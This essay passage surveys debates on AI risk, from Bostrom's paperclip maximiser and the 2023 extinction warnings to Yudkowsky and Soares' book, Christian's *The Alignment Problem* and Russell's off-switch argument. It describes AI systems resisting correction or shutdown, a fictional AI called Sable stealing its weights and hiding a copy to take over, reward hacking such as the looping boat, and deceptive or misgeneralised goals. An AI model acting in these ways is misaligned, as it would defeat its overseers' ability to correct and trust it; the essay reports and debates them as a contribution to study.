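The argument is weaker for some kinds of system. Staying switched on is most useful to a system whose goal extends far into the future and has no upper limit. A system that does one job and stops has much less reason to resist its owners. So does a system that is unsure what its owners want and defers to them, which is roughly what Russell proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019). Bostrom claims only that many intelligent agents would probably seek power and survival, so much of the risk depends on what companies choose to build and whether they know how to build it.

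### The paperclips

The most famous illustration of the argument comes from an earlier paper, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change this goal and turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Its programmers meant well but made a mistake. Paperclips are harmless and the machine doesn't hate anyone, so the danger must come from its power and single-mindedness.

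Journalists liked the paperclip example because it is funny, but the humor sometimes obscured its point. Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* uses the heading "Frankenstein's paperclips" and opens by saying that, as doomsday scenarios go, this one does not sound very frightening. It then explains that the story has a serious purpose. But Frankenstein's creature takes revenge on its maker, whereas Bostrom chose paperclips to get away from the idea of vengeful machines. In 2017 the designer Frank Lantz turned the example into a popular online game, *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player takes the role of the machine.

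The example is partly out of date. It suggests that a programmer types in a foolish instruction, but developers now train their systems on huge amounts of data, and any goals a system ends up with are a by-product of that training. Later versions of the argument are therefore less about a system following an instruction too literally and more about training that produces a goal nobody intended.

In 2003, despite the danger illustrated by his paperclip example, Bostrom wanted people to build a superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. Others later argued from the same premises to demand that nobody build one.

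### Ten weeks in 2023

*Superintelligence* sold well, but the argument reached a mass audience over about ten weeks in the spring of 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on 22 March. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the labs refused. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, Price and Häggström were among the signatories. In answers to questions about the letter, the Future of Life Institute (2023) said that not every signatory agreed with all of it.

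Two of the letter's four questions to readers concerned propaganda and the loss of jobs to automation, which people could already see or readily imagine. The other two concerned nonhuman minds that might replace us and the loss of control of civilization. None concerned bias, and the letter never mentions discrimination. Even so, several of the signatories' requests would help with present harms. They asked for independent audits and liability for AI-caused harm, both of which could help someone refused a loan by a biased program.

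Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger. A week later, he wrote in TIME that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for armies, and for governments to track every specialised chip that companies sell. He thought that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing centre, other countries should be willing to bomb it, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers believed he had proposed a nuclear attack, but he explained in a later note that he meant conventional airstrikes, and that the nuclear risk came from how the other country might respond.

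Yudkowsky also makes the article personal. He quotes an email from his partner about a child, Nina, who had just lost her first tooth, and writes of the fear that she would not get a chance to grow up. A newspaper story about a present harm might also feature a child and a grieving family, but Yudkowsky is describing a harm he predicts.

Then Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, left Google in May so that he could speak freely about the risks, as Fortune (2026) recalled when Jacob Coxon's resignation post went viral in September 2026. Unlike Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI from outside the industry, Hinton had helped to create the technology and gave up a job to criticise it.

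On 30 May more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, declaring that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like other threats to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the survey of the divide between ethics and safety research, also signed.

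The letter had several paragraphs of worries and a list of policies, whereas the 22-word statement names one danger and proposes no policy. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that he wanted experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies to be able to sign, and that he thought a menu of 30 interventions would dilute the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). The statement did win the signatures of company heads who had not signed the letter, which they were unlikely to sign because it called for a stop to their own training runs.

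The Center for AI Safety acknowledged present harms, but in places where few readers would look. The introduction to its statement mentions a "broad spectrum" of urgent risks, and its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says it is crucial to address the harm AI is already doing. In the release, Hendrycks names malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment, though not bias. The release's headline overstates the warning by putting the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed only that both should be global priorities.

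Critics pointed to risks the sentence omitted. On the day it appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest dangers of a technology usually come from the people who control it. A week later, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, and he put bias first among its real risks.

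### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Public talk of extinction faded after 2023 as people got used to AI at work and at school. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduces Nate Soares as someone who did not move on. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In September 2025, the two published a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title literally. They argue that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like current methods and understanding to build an artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that is better than every human at almost every mental task.

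Some people who put advanced-system risk first expect AI to become more intelligent than people, though they don't say when. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and stand to profit from it, AI systems can speed up AI research, and no law of physics keeps machines less intelligent than people.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their case for disaster with how companies make AI systems, which they say are "grown, not crafted". Engineers set up billions of numbers, called weights, and an automatic process adjusts them until the system performs well. Nobody can read the resulting weights the way a programmer reads code. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

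They then argue that training a system to succeed produces something like wanting. The chess program Stockfish protects its queen and sets traps as if it wanted to win, whether or not it feels anything. A system trained to finish long and difficult jobs will likewise act as if it wanted things. This answers the complaint in *The AI Con* that there is nothing in a chatbot to align, since the argument depends only on how a system behaves.

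But a superintelligence may not want what its makers hoped it would. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and it produced people who love ice cream. A taste for sugar and fat helped people survive until supermarkets made both easy to get. The authors expect a similar gap between what training rewards and what a superintelligence pursues once it has options it lacked in training. In one of their parables, birdlike aliens care intensely about having the correct number of stones in a nest, and find it hard to believe that any intelligent species would not. People make the same mistake when they expect a machine to be kind because kindness is sensible.

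*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses history to argue that humanity would lose to a superintelligent AI. An Aztec on the coast seeing his first Spanish ship could guess that the strangers were dangerous, but not that they carried sticks that kill at a distance. A cavalry regiment of 1825 would be just as helpless against a modern army. The book then spends three chapters on an invented AI called Sable, which steals its own weights, runs a hidden copy of itself, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It later becomes a full superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants. The book presents Sable as only one possible path because, it argues, nobody can predict the actual one, just as a novice can be sure of losing to the chess program Stockfish without knowing which moves will beat him.

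Their proposed remedy follows the *Time* article. They want an international treaty to shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence and to monitor most of the world's powerful AI chips. The threshold for monitoring would be low, with a ban on owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 unmonitored.

### Why they won't soften it

Many people who share some of these fears would prefer warnings that say what "might" happen. Yudkowsky gave his reasons for speaking more bluntly in the *Time* article. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard of the danger, they often said that maybe nobody should build such a thing. He thought this was saner than anything he'd heard inside the industry, and that people who reacted so sensibly deserved to know how bad he believed things were. He also had a practical reason, which was that no government will accept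 a worldwide ban enforced by airstrikes if it has heard the problem described as one concern among many. In a note added the next day, he cited George Orwell's view that writers help brutal policies along when they hide the harm in vague words. If the treaty needed force, he would say so and let people argue that the force wasn't justified.

When Scott Alexander was advising on AI safety grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it ahead of groups with Harvard graduates or Hinton on their side. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he reports the answer as "moral clarity". Most people in the field, including Alexander, are uncertain and their public messages reflect that, but MIRI's staff are certain, so a milder message would misrepresent what they believe. This is a good defence of their honesty, but reviewers mainly questioned whether they should be so certain.

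### The reviews

The publisher's description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Apple Books calls it an instant bestseller and says that the *New Yorker* and the *Guardian* both put it among the best books of 2025. Attitudes had already begun to change before the book came out. A month earlier, Wong (2025) wrote in *The Atlantic*, in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, that the industry's apocalyptic voices were becoming harder to dismiss.

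Some reviewers of the book came from far outside the field. Lawson (2025), who edits a journal for family doctors, was almost embarrassed by how melodramatic the message sounded. In a review titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Lawson warned readers already anxious about war and climate change that the book would not help. In the *Guardian*, Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, pointed out that many predicted disasters never happened, and that Yudkowsky himself once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. But he added that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. Yudkowsky's bad record is a reason to trust his confidence less, but it doesn't weaken the argument about training. Transformer's *Book Review* called the book a wake-up call that was a chore to read.

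Hostile reviewers mostly objected to the quality of the evidence. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, the critic for the libertarian magazine Reason wanted extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim but found thought experiments and unexamined premises. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* conceded that the argument was urgent but judged it "not well developed", and connected the book to Yudkowsky's earlier career as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. Clara Collier knows the authors' older work well, and her criticism was harder to dismiss. In *More Was Possible*, she found the book more accessible than that work but "significantly less coherent", with examples that don't quite make sense.

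Kraus (2025) published the most detailed criticism, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, on the law and security site Lawfare, and also compared the book with its authors' online answers to objections. Kraus thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading because engineers can monitor AI development, pause it, run clever tests and change its course, and companies have to sell the results under European law, while evolution had no such constraints. In their online answers, the authors accept that some comparisons make alignment look easier, but give reasons why superintelligence might be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which do not copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that this is just another analogy, and that the precursors of superintelligence have so far been fairly harmless chat assistants.

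They also disagree about whether AI could help with alignment. If near-future systems can do useful alignment research without being dangerous, developers might use each generation to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be too clever to trust, and that humans cannot tell a correct solution from a wrong one. The second claim is sweeping, since people often check answers they could not have found. But checking is much harder when the source of the answer may be trying to deceive them.

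Kraus uses the Sable story to argue against its authors, pointing to places where someone could have stopped the machine. Tighter security could have kept it from stealing its weights, and cheaper AI systems could have read its messages. When Kraus suggests that billions of other AI agents might oppose a takeover, the authors reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that they might cooperate with each other instead.

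Kraus also finds the people in the story implausibly careless. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI laws. By late 2026 the leading companies were testing their models for dangerous behaviour and governments had begun to regulate AI, which supports his point that society changes as the technology does.

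### A broader coalition

In October 2025, a month after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published the *Superintelligence Statement*. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Unlike the 2023 sentence, the statement proposes a specific policy. Unlike the book, it sets conditions for lifting the ban and does not predict that everyone will die. Its introduction lists the loss of livelihoods, freedom and dignity as risks, along with extinction. People with very different views signed it, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In 2026, members of Congress proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

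The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) brought the question to cinemas. Co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. He interviews people who expect catastrophe, people who expect abundance, and the heads of several AI companies. Roher starts from the same parental fear that Yudkowsky described when he used Nina's tooth to explain why he would not compromise. But Roher ends up between the pessimists and the optimists, as the word "apocaloptimist" suggests.

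### What happens to bias

Most of these works leave bias out. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom called the issues raised by superintelligence "quite distinct" from those of existing systems, and Yudkowsky's *Time* article does not discuss discrimination. Hinton did address bias, telling CNN in 2023 that the concerns Gebru had raised were not as "existentially serious" as machines that become more intelligent than us and take over.

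Writers who put advanced-system risk first could have begun with present-day bias instead. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) opens with a hypothetical bank whose algorithm recommends which mortgage applications to approve. The algorithm isn't given the applicants' race, yet it accepts white applicants and rejects equally qualified black ones. If it is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. With a more transparent method, an auditor might discover that it relies on addresses in poor neighbourhoods, a proxy for race. Bostrom and Yudkowsky used the example to show that people were handing important decisions to systems they could not inspect. They wrote it five years before ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS.

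"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" treats discrimination by a bank's mortgage algorithm as a lesser problem than the risks of general AI. It describes a general AI that acts in thousands of situations its designers never imagined as a "qualitatively different class of problem". An auditor can compare the bank's decisions with what a fair lender would do, but nobody can list in advance everything that a general system should and shouldn't do. The opacity that hid the discrimination also hides the goals of a more capable machine. The mortgage example could therefore have introduced the argument to readers worried about unfair lending, but by 2025 Yudkowsky was leading with extinction.

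### No second try

The best reasons for leading with extinction and for leading with Zilly both start from the fact that people can put right a harm once someone has suffered it. Societies usually make technology safer by finding out whom it has hurt. Yudkowsky argues in *Time* that nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. If the public waits for victims before taking up this danger, it will be too late.

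The number of people who could die strengthens the case. A 1 percent chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive means an average of 83 million deaths, not counting people not yet born. Calculations like this can even justify the treaty. Suppose that enforcing it raised the chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people by one percentage point, an average of 10 million deaths. The treaty would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by about an eighth of a percentage point. But the result depends on the probabilities chosen, and no one has measured either of these changes in risk.

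The best objection is that the whole argument concerns systems nobody has observed. Some critics think such systems are impossible, at least for now. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. This is also a forecast, and a riskier one to rely on after a year in which AI did original work at the top of mathematics.

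Kraus makes the objection without assuming any limit on progress. Kraus argues that the claim of no second try depends on a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to kill everyone. If abilities grow gradually, developers may get many tries, with failures that are damaging but survivable. The authors reply that methods that worked on weak systems may fail on the first system that could win a fight with humanity, much as a spacecraft can pass every test on Earth and then break down near Mars, where engineers can't retrieve it for repair.

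The reply gives a good reason not to take much comfort from tests on weaker systems. But it also makes the theory hard to disprove, because misbehavior counts as a warning and good behavior may mean the machine is waiting. People who argue this way should tell the public what evidence would reassure them, such as a reliable method for reading a system's goals from its weights. Otherwise a reader can't tell a 5 percent danger from the 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI that, according to Kraus, Yudkowsky once gave a New York Times columnist.

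## The case that they are one problem

Bostrom and Yudkowsky used a biased mortgage program to introduce a danger they considered different in kind. Other writers think the difference is mostly one of degree. In their view, biased software and an AI system that escapes human control both go wrong because people give a machine an objective that doesn't match what they want.

Brian Christian, who writes about computer science for general readers, did the most to bring this view to the public with *The Alignment Problem* (2020). He described the book's origins in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*. When he began working on it full time in 2016, he thought that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had raised one alarm and O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* another. That summer ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS, and Dario Amodei, who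 now runs Anthropic, and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned abstract worries into tasks for engineers. Christian suspected that both were "part of the same project" of making machine-learning systems do what people want, from a parole formula with six numbers to a language model with 100 billion. He interviewed about 100 people for the book, and roughly half of those he asked agreed with him, including Amodei.

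### A boat that never finished

The simplest example comes from a video game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by OpenAI's Jack Clark and Amodei, describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train an AI agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to repeat whatever earns a reward. Human players want to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress, but OpenAI's staff assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

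The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing each turn to hit them as they came back. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it didn't need to finish the race to score on average 20 percent more than human players.

Google DeepMind (2020) explained the mistake more exactly. An agent rewarded only at the finish line may never reach it by accident, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, but these can change which strategy is best. One way to prevent this is to reward only net progress. If the boat gains 10 points for each stretch of the course it travels forwards and loses 10 for each it travels backwards, a full circle earns nothing. In CoastRunners, every circle earned points, so the boat scored more by circling than by racing.

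Clark and Amodei found the boat funny, but thought it illustrated a general danger of relying on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". They suggested having the agent imitate human racers, asking a person to rate its attempts, or training it on many other racing games so that it learns the point is usually to finish. They warned that these methods could fail too. For example, an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road doesn't matter much in any game.

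### The patients who cost too little

American hospitals run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital, with records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3 percent of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

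The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's costs for the coming year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Northpointe had defended COMPAS by arguing that a score meant nearly the same thing for both races, and by that standard the health software was a fair predictor of costs. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

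The explanation is that Black patients receive less care. They cost about $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or get time off work. Trust also matters. In a randomised trial that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Someone who gets less care costs less, so software that predicts costs accurately will rate her as healthier than she is.

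The researchers then simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The proportion of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. These figures describe the make-up of the selected group, not the proportion of Black patients who receive help, though the paper's abstract is easy to misread that way.

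That simulation relied on data about how ill patients turned out to be, which no software would have in advance. For a more realistic estimate, the team trained three programs of its own that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each program scored highest.

| What the program predicted | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
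|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group, and made cost predictions only modestly less accurate. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, by 84 percent.

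The software used to find patients who needed extra care was biased, because Black patients were less likely to get help than equally ill white patients. It was also a specification failure, because the software predicted costs well but was bad at finding the people who needed care. Fixing it required only a better target, without any rule about race. COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is harder to fix because people wanted it to meet two conflicting standards of fairness.

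The health software's failure is more worrying than the boat's because it was harder to notice. Anyone watching the screen could see the boat burning and going round in circles. The people who checked the health software missed its mistake because they measured accuracy in dollars too, as the Society of Actuaries did when it evaluated ten leading programs of this kind. When people test a system against the same proxy they trained it on, a specification failure can look like success.

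### From biased data to human values

Christian arranged his book to lead readers from cases like the hospital's to much more capable machines. Its three parts are "Prophecy", about systems that predict; "Agency", about systems that act; and "Normativity", about how a machine could learn what people value. Grabb (2024) goes through these parts chapter by chapter in *The Alignment Problem*, a review for forensic psychiatrists named after the book.

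"Prophecy" covers representation, fairness and transparency. Its cases include an image classifier that labelled Black people as gorillas, language models that absorbed stereotypes about women, face recognition that worked badly for minorities, and COMPAS. It also includes the boat and a medical program whose mistake had nothing to do with prejudice. *The Alignment Problem*, a summary written for the Alignment Newsletter, quotes the medical case at length. Researchers were training programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and one program learned that patients with asthma were at low risk and could be treated at home. The pattern was real, but only because doctors had sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, so a hospital that followed the program would have withheld the care that was keeping them alive.

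The researcher Rich Caruana had trained a neural network on the same data, and he realised it must have learned the same rule, though nobody could see it. Two decades later he examined the data with a model he could read. According to that model, chest pain, heart disease and being over 100 also lowered a patient's risk. As with the health-cost software, the records reflected the care patients had received, and the program treated this as a measure of how ill they were. A reader who has just learned about racial bias can recognise the same mistake here, though discrimination didn't cause it.

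In "Agency" Christian turns to rewards, and much of it is history. The psychologist B. F. Skinner once tried to teach a pigeon to bowl. He waited to reward its first swipe at the ball, but it never swiped. When he instead rewarded it for looking at the ball, and then for anything closer to a swipe, it was knocking the ball about within minutes. The targets in CoastRunners were similarly meant to reward steps toward the goal.

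Another story in this part best connects present systems to future ones. The computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulated world of creatures that inherited their likes and dislikes and learned during their lives how to satisfy them. Creatures that liked trees survived because they could hide there from predators. But as they got better at staying near trees, they stopped leaving to find food, and starved. They had already reproduced by then, so evolution never removed the fault. Liking trees was a good enough objective only while the creatures were bad at pursuing it. If AI objectives work this way, a system could become dangerous simply by becoming more competent.

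"Normativity" is about objectives that nobody can write down. A driver, for example, wants to arrive quickly without speeding, or without speeding too much, and to keep to the middle of the lane unless there is a cyclist. It is easier to tell a machine to watch a driver and copy. Christian covers imitation, then ways for a machine to infer people's goals from what they do or from which of two attempts they prefer, and finally how a machine should act when it is still unsure of those goals. One cautious approach penalises the machine for steps it can't undo. Researchers at DeepMind tested this in a simple warehouse game where an agent can push boxes but not pull them, so it can't get a box out of a corner. With the right penalty, the agent puts a box in a corner only if it can't finish the level otherwise.

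Christian told 80,000 Hours that he put the bias cases first as an "on-ramp" for people who had never thought about the safety of self-driving cars, let alone more general AI. He wanted readers to see the same kind of failure get worse as systems became more powerful. He also thought the field could perhaps stop using the paperclip story, since it now had plenty of real failures to describe.

### What readers took from the book

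Many readers focused on the parts closest to their own concerns. The early examples in Publishers Weekly's review, *The Alignment Problem*, were about face recognition that fails for people of one race or sex. O'Neil's endorsement on Christian's website praised his survey of the "AI fairness" community and its philosophical quandaries. *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, treated the book as a warning about autonomous weapons. Grabb wanted psychiatrists to ask how AI agents would respond to suicidal people, and how much explanation a doctor should demand before following a program's advice.

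Two readers who began the book with doubts were more surprised. Bayesian Investor's *The Alignment Problem* (2021) starts from a worry about AI powerful enough to subjugate humanity, and from the view that most writers on present-day AI miss the scale of that danger. It concludes that Christian's examples might lead readers to wonder whether today's mistakes are a small part of a larger problem, though it is hard to tell how serious Christian himself thinks the threat is. A reviewer on the Alignment Forum expected vague arguments and searched the book for errors, but found that Christian kept addressing apparent omissions a few pages later.

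Bayesian Investor's review suggests that a book can start with bias without losing a reader who worries about catastrophe. It is weak evidence that starting with bias leads readers to worry about advanced AI, as Christian intended, because the blogger already believed advanced AI could be dangerous. Better evidence would be a reader who bought the book because of COMPAS and finished it worried about losing control of AI. O'Neil's endorsement does not provide that evidence, since it mentions only fairness.

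### King Midas and the uncertain machine

Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, had made a similar argument a year earlier in *Human Compatible*. He calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". Researchers count a machine as intelligent if its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, so people give it a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell thinks this will fail as machines become more capable, because people can rarely state an objective completely and correctly. He compares them to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat.

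Russell (2014) explained the difficulty in mathematical terms in *Of myths and moonshine*. If a system can affect *n* features of the world but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. For example, if a delivery firm's software counts only fuel and speed, it will schedule no breaks at all for drivers, because each break slows deliveries by a few minutes and the objective gives no weight to breaks.

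*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the dangerous objectives as ones "that we ourselves have inserted", so the argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to invent its own purposes. A sufficiently capable machine would also protect its objective, for the reasons Bostrom gave.

Russell's main present-day example is social media. He argues that software which maximises clicks can learn what users like, but can also change users so that their clicks become easier to predict. People with extreme political views are more predictable, so the software pushes users towards extremes. He summed this up in his 2020 lecture slides as "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!"

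If this is happening, it strongly links present harms to the risks of advanced systems, but Russell states it more confidently than the evidence allows. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do this but doubted that existing ones did, because changing people's preferences is hard and software can gain more clicks by showing them what they already like. The discussion also suggested that training might favour extreme content anyway, because such content gets clicks immediately. One reply pointed out that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, which can train software to take users' later reactions into account. Christian compared this to DeepMind's game-playing systems, which used the same design, and said that "we are the Atari game". That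 is a reason for concern about what such systems could learn, but it doesn't show that they have changed anyone's politics.

Russell's remedy is to give up fixed objectives. He proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a box of old letters. It estimates a 60 percent chance that its owner would be pleased, which is worth 10 points, and a 40 percent chance that she would be upset, which is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and lets her stop it, she will do so only when she would be upset, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average. In general, if *U* is the value of the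 action to her, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. This is never less than E[*U*], the value of acting at once, or 0, the value of switching off.

The extra value comes from the robot's uncertainty. If it were sure that she would be pleased, acting at once and waiting would both be worth 10, so it would gain nothing from letting her decide. The calculation also depends on her knowing what she wants. If she chose wrongly more than 40 percent of the time, the robot would do better by ignoring her.

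Russell supports only part of Christian's case. In *If We Succeed* he lists bias, surveillance and cybercrime as problems that other contributors to the volume address, and says his own concern is general-purpose AI. But his explanation of why general-purpose AI is dangerous also fits the hospital's mistake.

### Whose objective?

Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's decision to predict costs reasonable, because hospitals run these programmes partly to save money. This makes the software a less clear example of specification failure. If saving money was the hospital's real aim, the software was well specified and did roughly what the hospital wanted, but it still passed over sick Black patients.

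The main objection from AI ethics is that a system can carry out its owner's wishes perfectly and still be unjust, because discrimination often serves somebody's interests. Bristow and colleagues think the word "alignment" is misleading because it suggests there are two well-defined things to line up. People want conflicting things, and people who have long been disadvantaged may have learned to expect little, so a system that gives them only what they ask for may leave them badly off.

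Christian's interviewer, Robert Wiblin, raised a version of this objection. Christian had described climate change and inequality as alignment problems, because societies pursue profit and economic growth, which match what people care about only up to a point. Wiblin replied that everyone has long known that profit and the public interest diverge on climate, and that the problem persists because particular groups benefit from it and are winning the political fight. Christian said this was "totally fair".

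Some people who work on advanced-system risk have a similar worry. *Alignment is not all you need* asks the reader to suppose that researchers have solved alignment and that governments have agreed to allow only aligned systems. Whoever controlled those systems would still control most of the world's productive capacity.

Christian responds by treating these conflicts as part of alignment. He had planned a tenth chapter on how a machine should serve many people who want different things, but the book was already about 18 months late. He knew the subject was difficult, because the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Christian's position is consistent, since any definition of alignment has to specify whose intentions and values count, but it makes the shared problem much harder to solve by engineering.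 OpenAI could have fixed the boat by changing its reward, and the manufacturer improved the health software by changing what it predicted. Neither kind of change can settle whether a hospital should save money or treat the sickest people first, or make it easier for Black patients to see a doctor.

### Machines that resist correction

People who put advanced systems first object for a different reason. The health software did not stop researchers from correcting it, and OpenAI's staff could switch off the boat at any time. A system like the one Bostrom feared would resist correction, so people would need both a better objective and a way to install it despite that resistance.

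One possible reply, based on Russell's robot, is that a machine resists correction because it is certain of its objective, so its resistance comes from the same error that made the boat circle. If so, one change in how people build machines would address both problems. But the proof applies to an idealised robot that reasons correctly about its owner's wishes, and developers still have to build a real system that does.

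A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its designers have chosen the right reward. Researchers trained an agent on a game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent went to the end of the level instead of to the coin. A better-written objective would not have prevented this, so Russell's account of objectives that people "inserted" does not cover it.

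Christian's account handles it better. He described an OpenAI robot that was supposed to move an object to a particular place but moved it somewhere that looked right only from the camera's angle. Christian did not consider this deception. Nobody had given the robot examples that distinguished the right position from one that looked right. Similarly, nobody had shown the other agent a coin in the middle of a level, and the pneumonia records did not show what happened to asthmatics without intensive care. All three systems learned something that matched what people wanted in training but not elsewhere.

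Deception is harder to fit into this account, because a system that deceives people knows what they want to hear. In 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, Christian worried less about deliberate deception than about systems that say whatever works, whether or not it is true. He expected a long struggle with ordinary misalignment before deception became a concern, though he thought it lay "at the end of that road".

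Even if the two problems are stages of the same problem, solving the earlier one may not be enough to solve the later one, and Christian allowed for that possibility. He disagreed with MIRI's view that AI abilities might leap ahead suddenly and that nobody could make current methods safe. But he was relieved that its 20 or 30 staff were working on the possibility, and said he would rest easier if several hundred people were.

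## The case for treating AI as an ordinary technology

Christian, Russell and Yudkowsky all think people will have to align machines far more capable than today's. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that safety will come mainly from alignment. They expect people to keep control of AI much as they do of aircraft and power stations, through inspections, security and law. They think most damage from AI will come from what people and companies choose to do with it.

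### From snake oil to "normal"

Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) is about products that do not and cannot work as their sellers claim. They are fairly generous to chatbots and mainly criticize software sold as able to predict what individuals will do, such as who will commit a crime or be good at a job. They describe a contest in which 160 teams of researchers used thousands of facts about each family to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades. The best entries did little better than a simple formula with four inputs.

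This complaint about COMPAS differs from ProPublica's. If nobody can forecast a defendant's future well, equalizing error rates across races still leaves judges relying on a poor forecast.

In *At a glance*, a guide to their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their later work as more forward-looking. That work began with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They use it to reject the idea of AI as a separate species that will save or destroy humanity.

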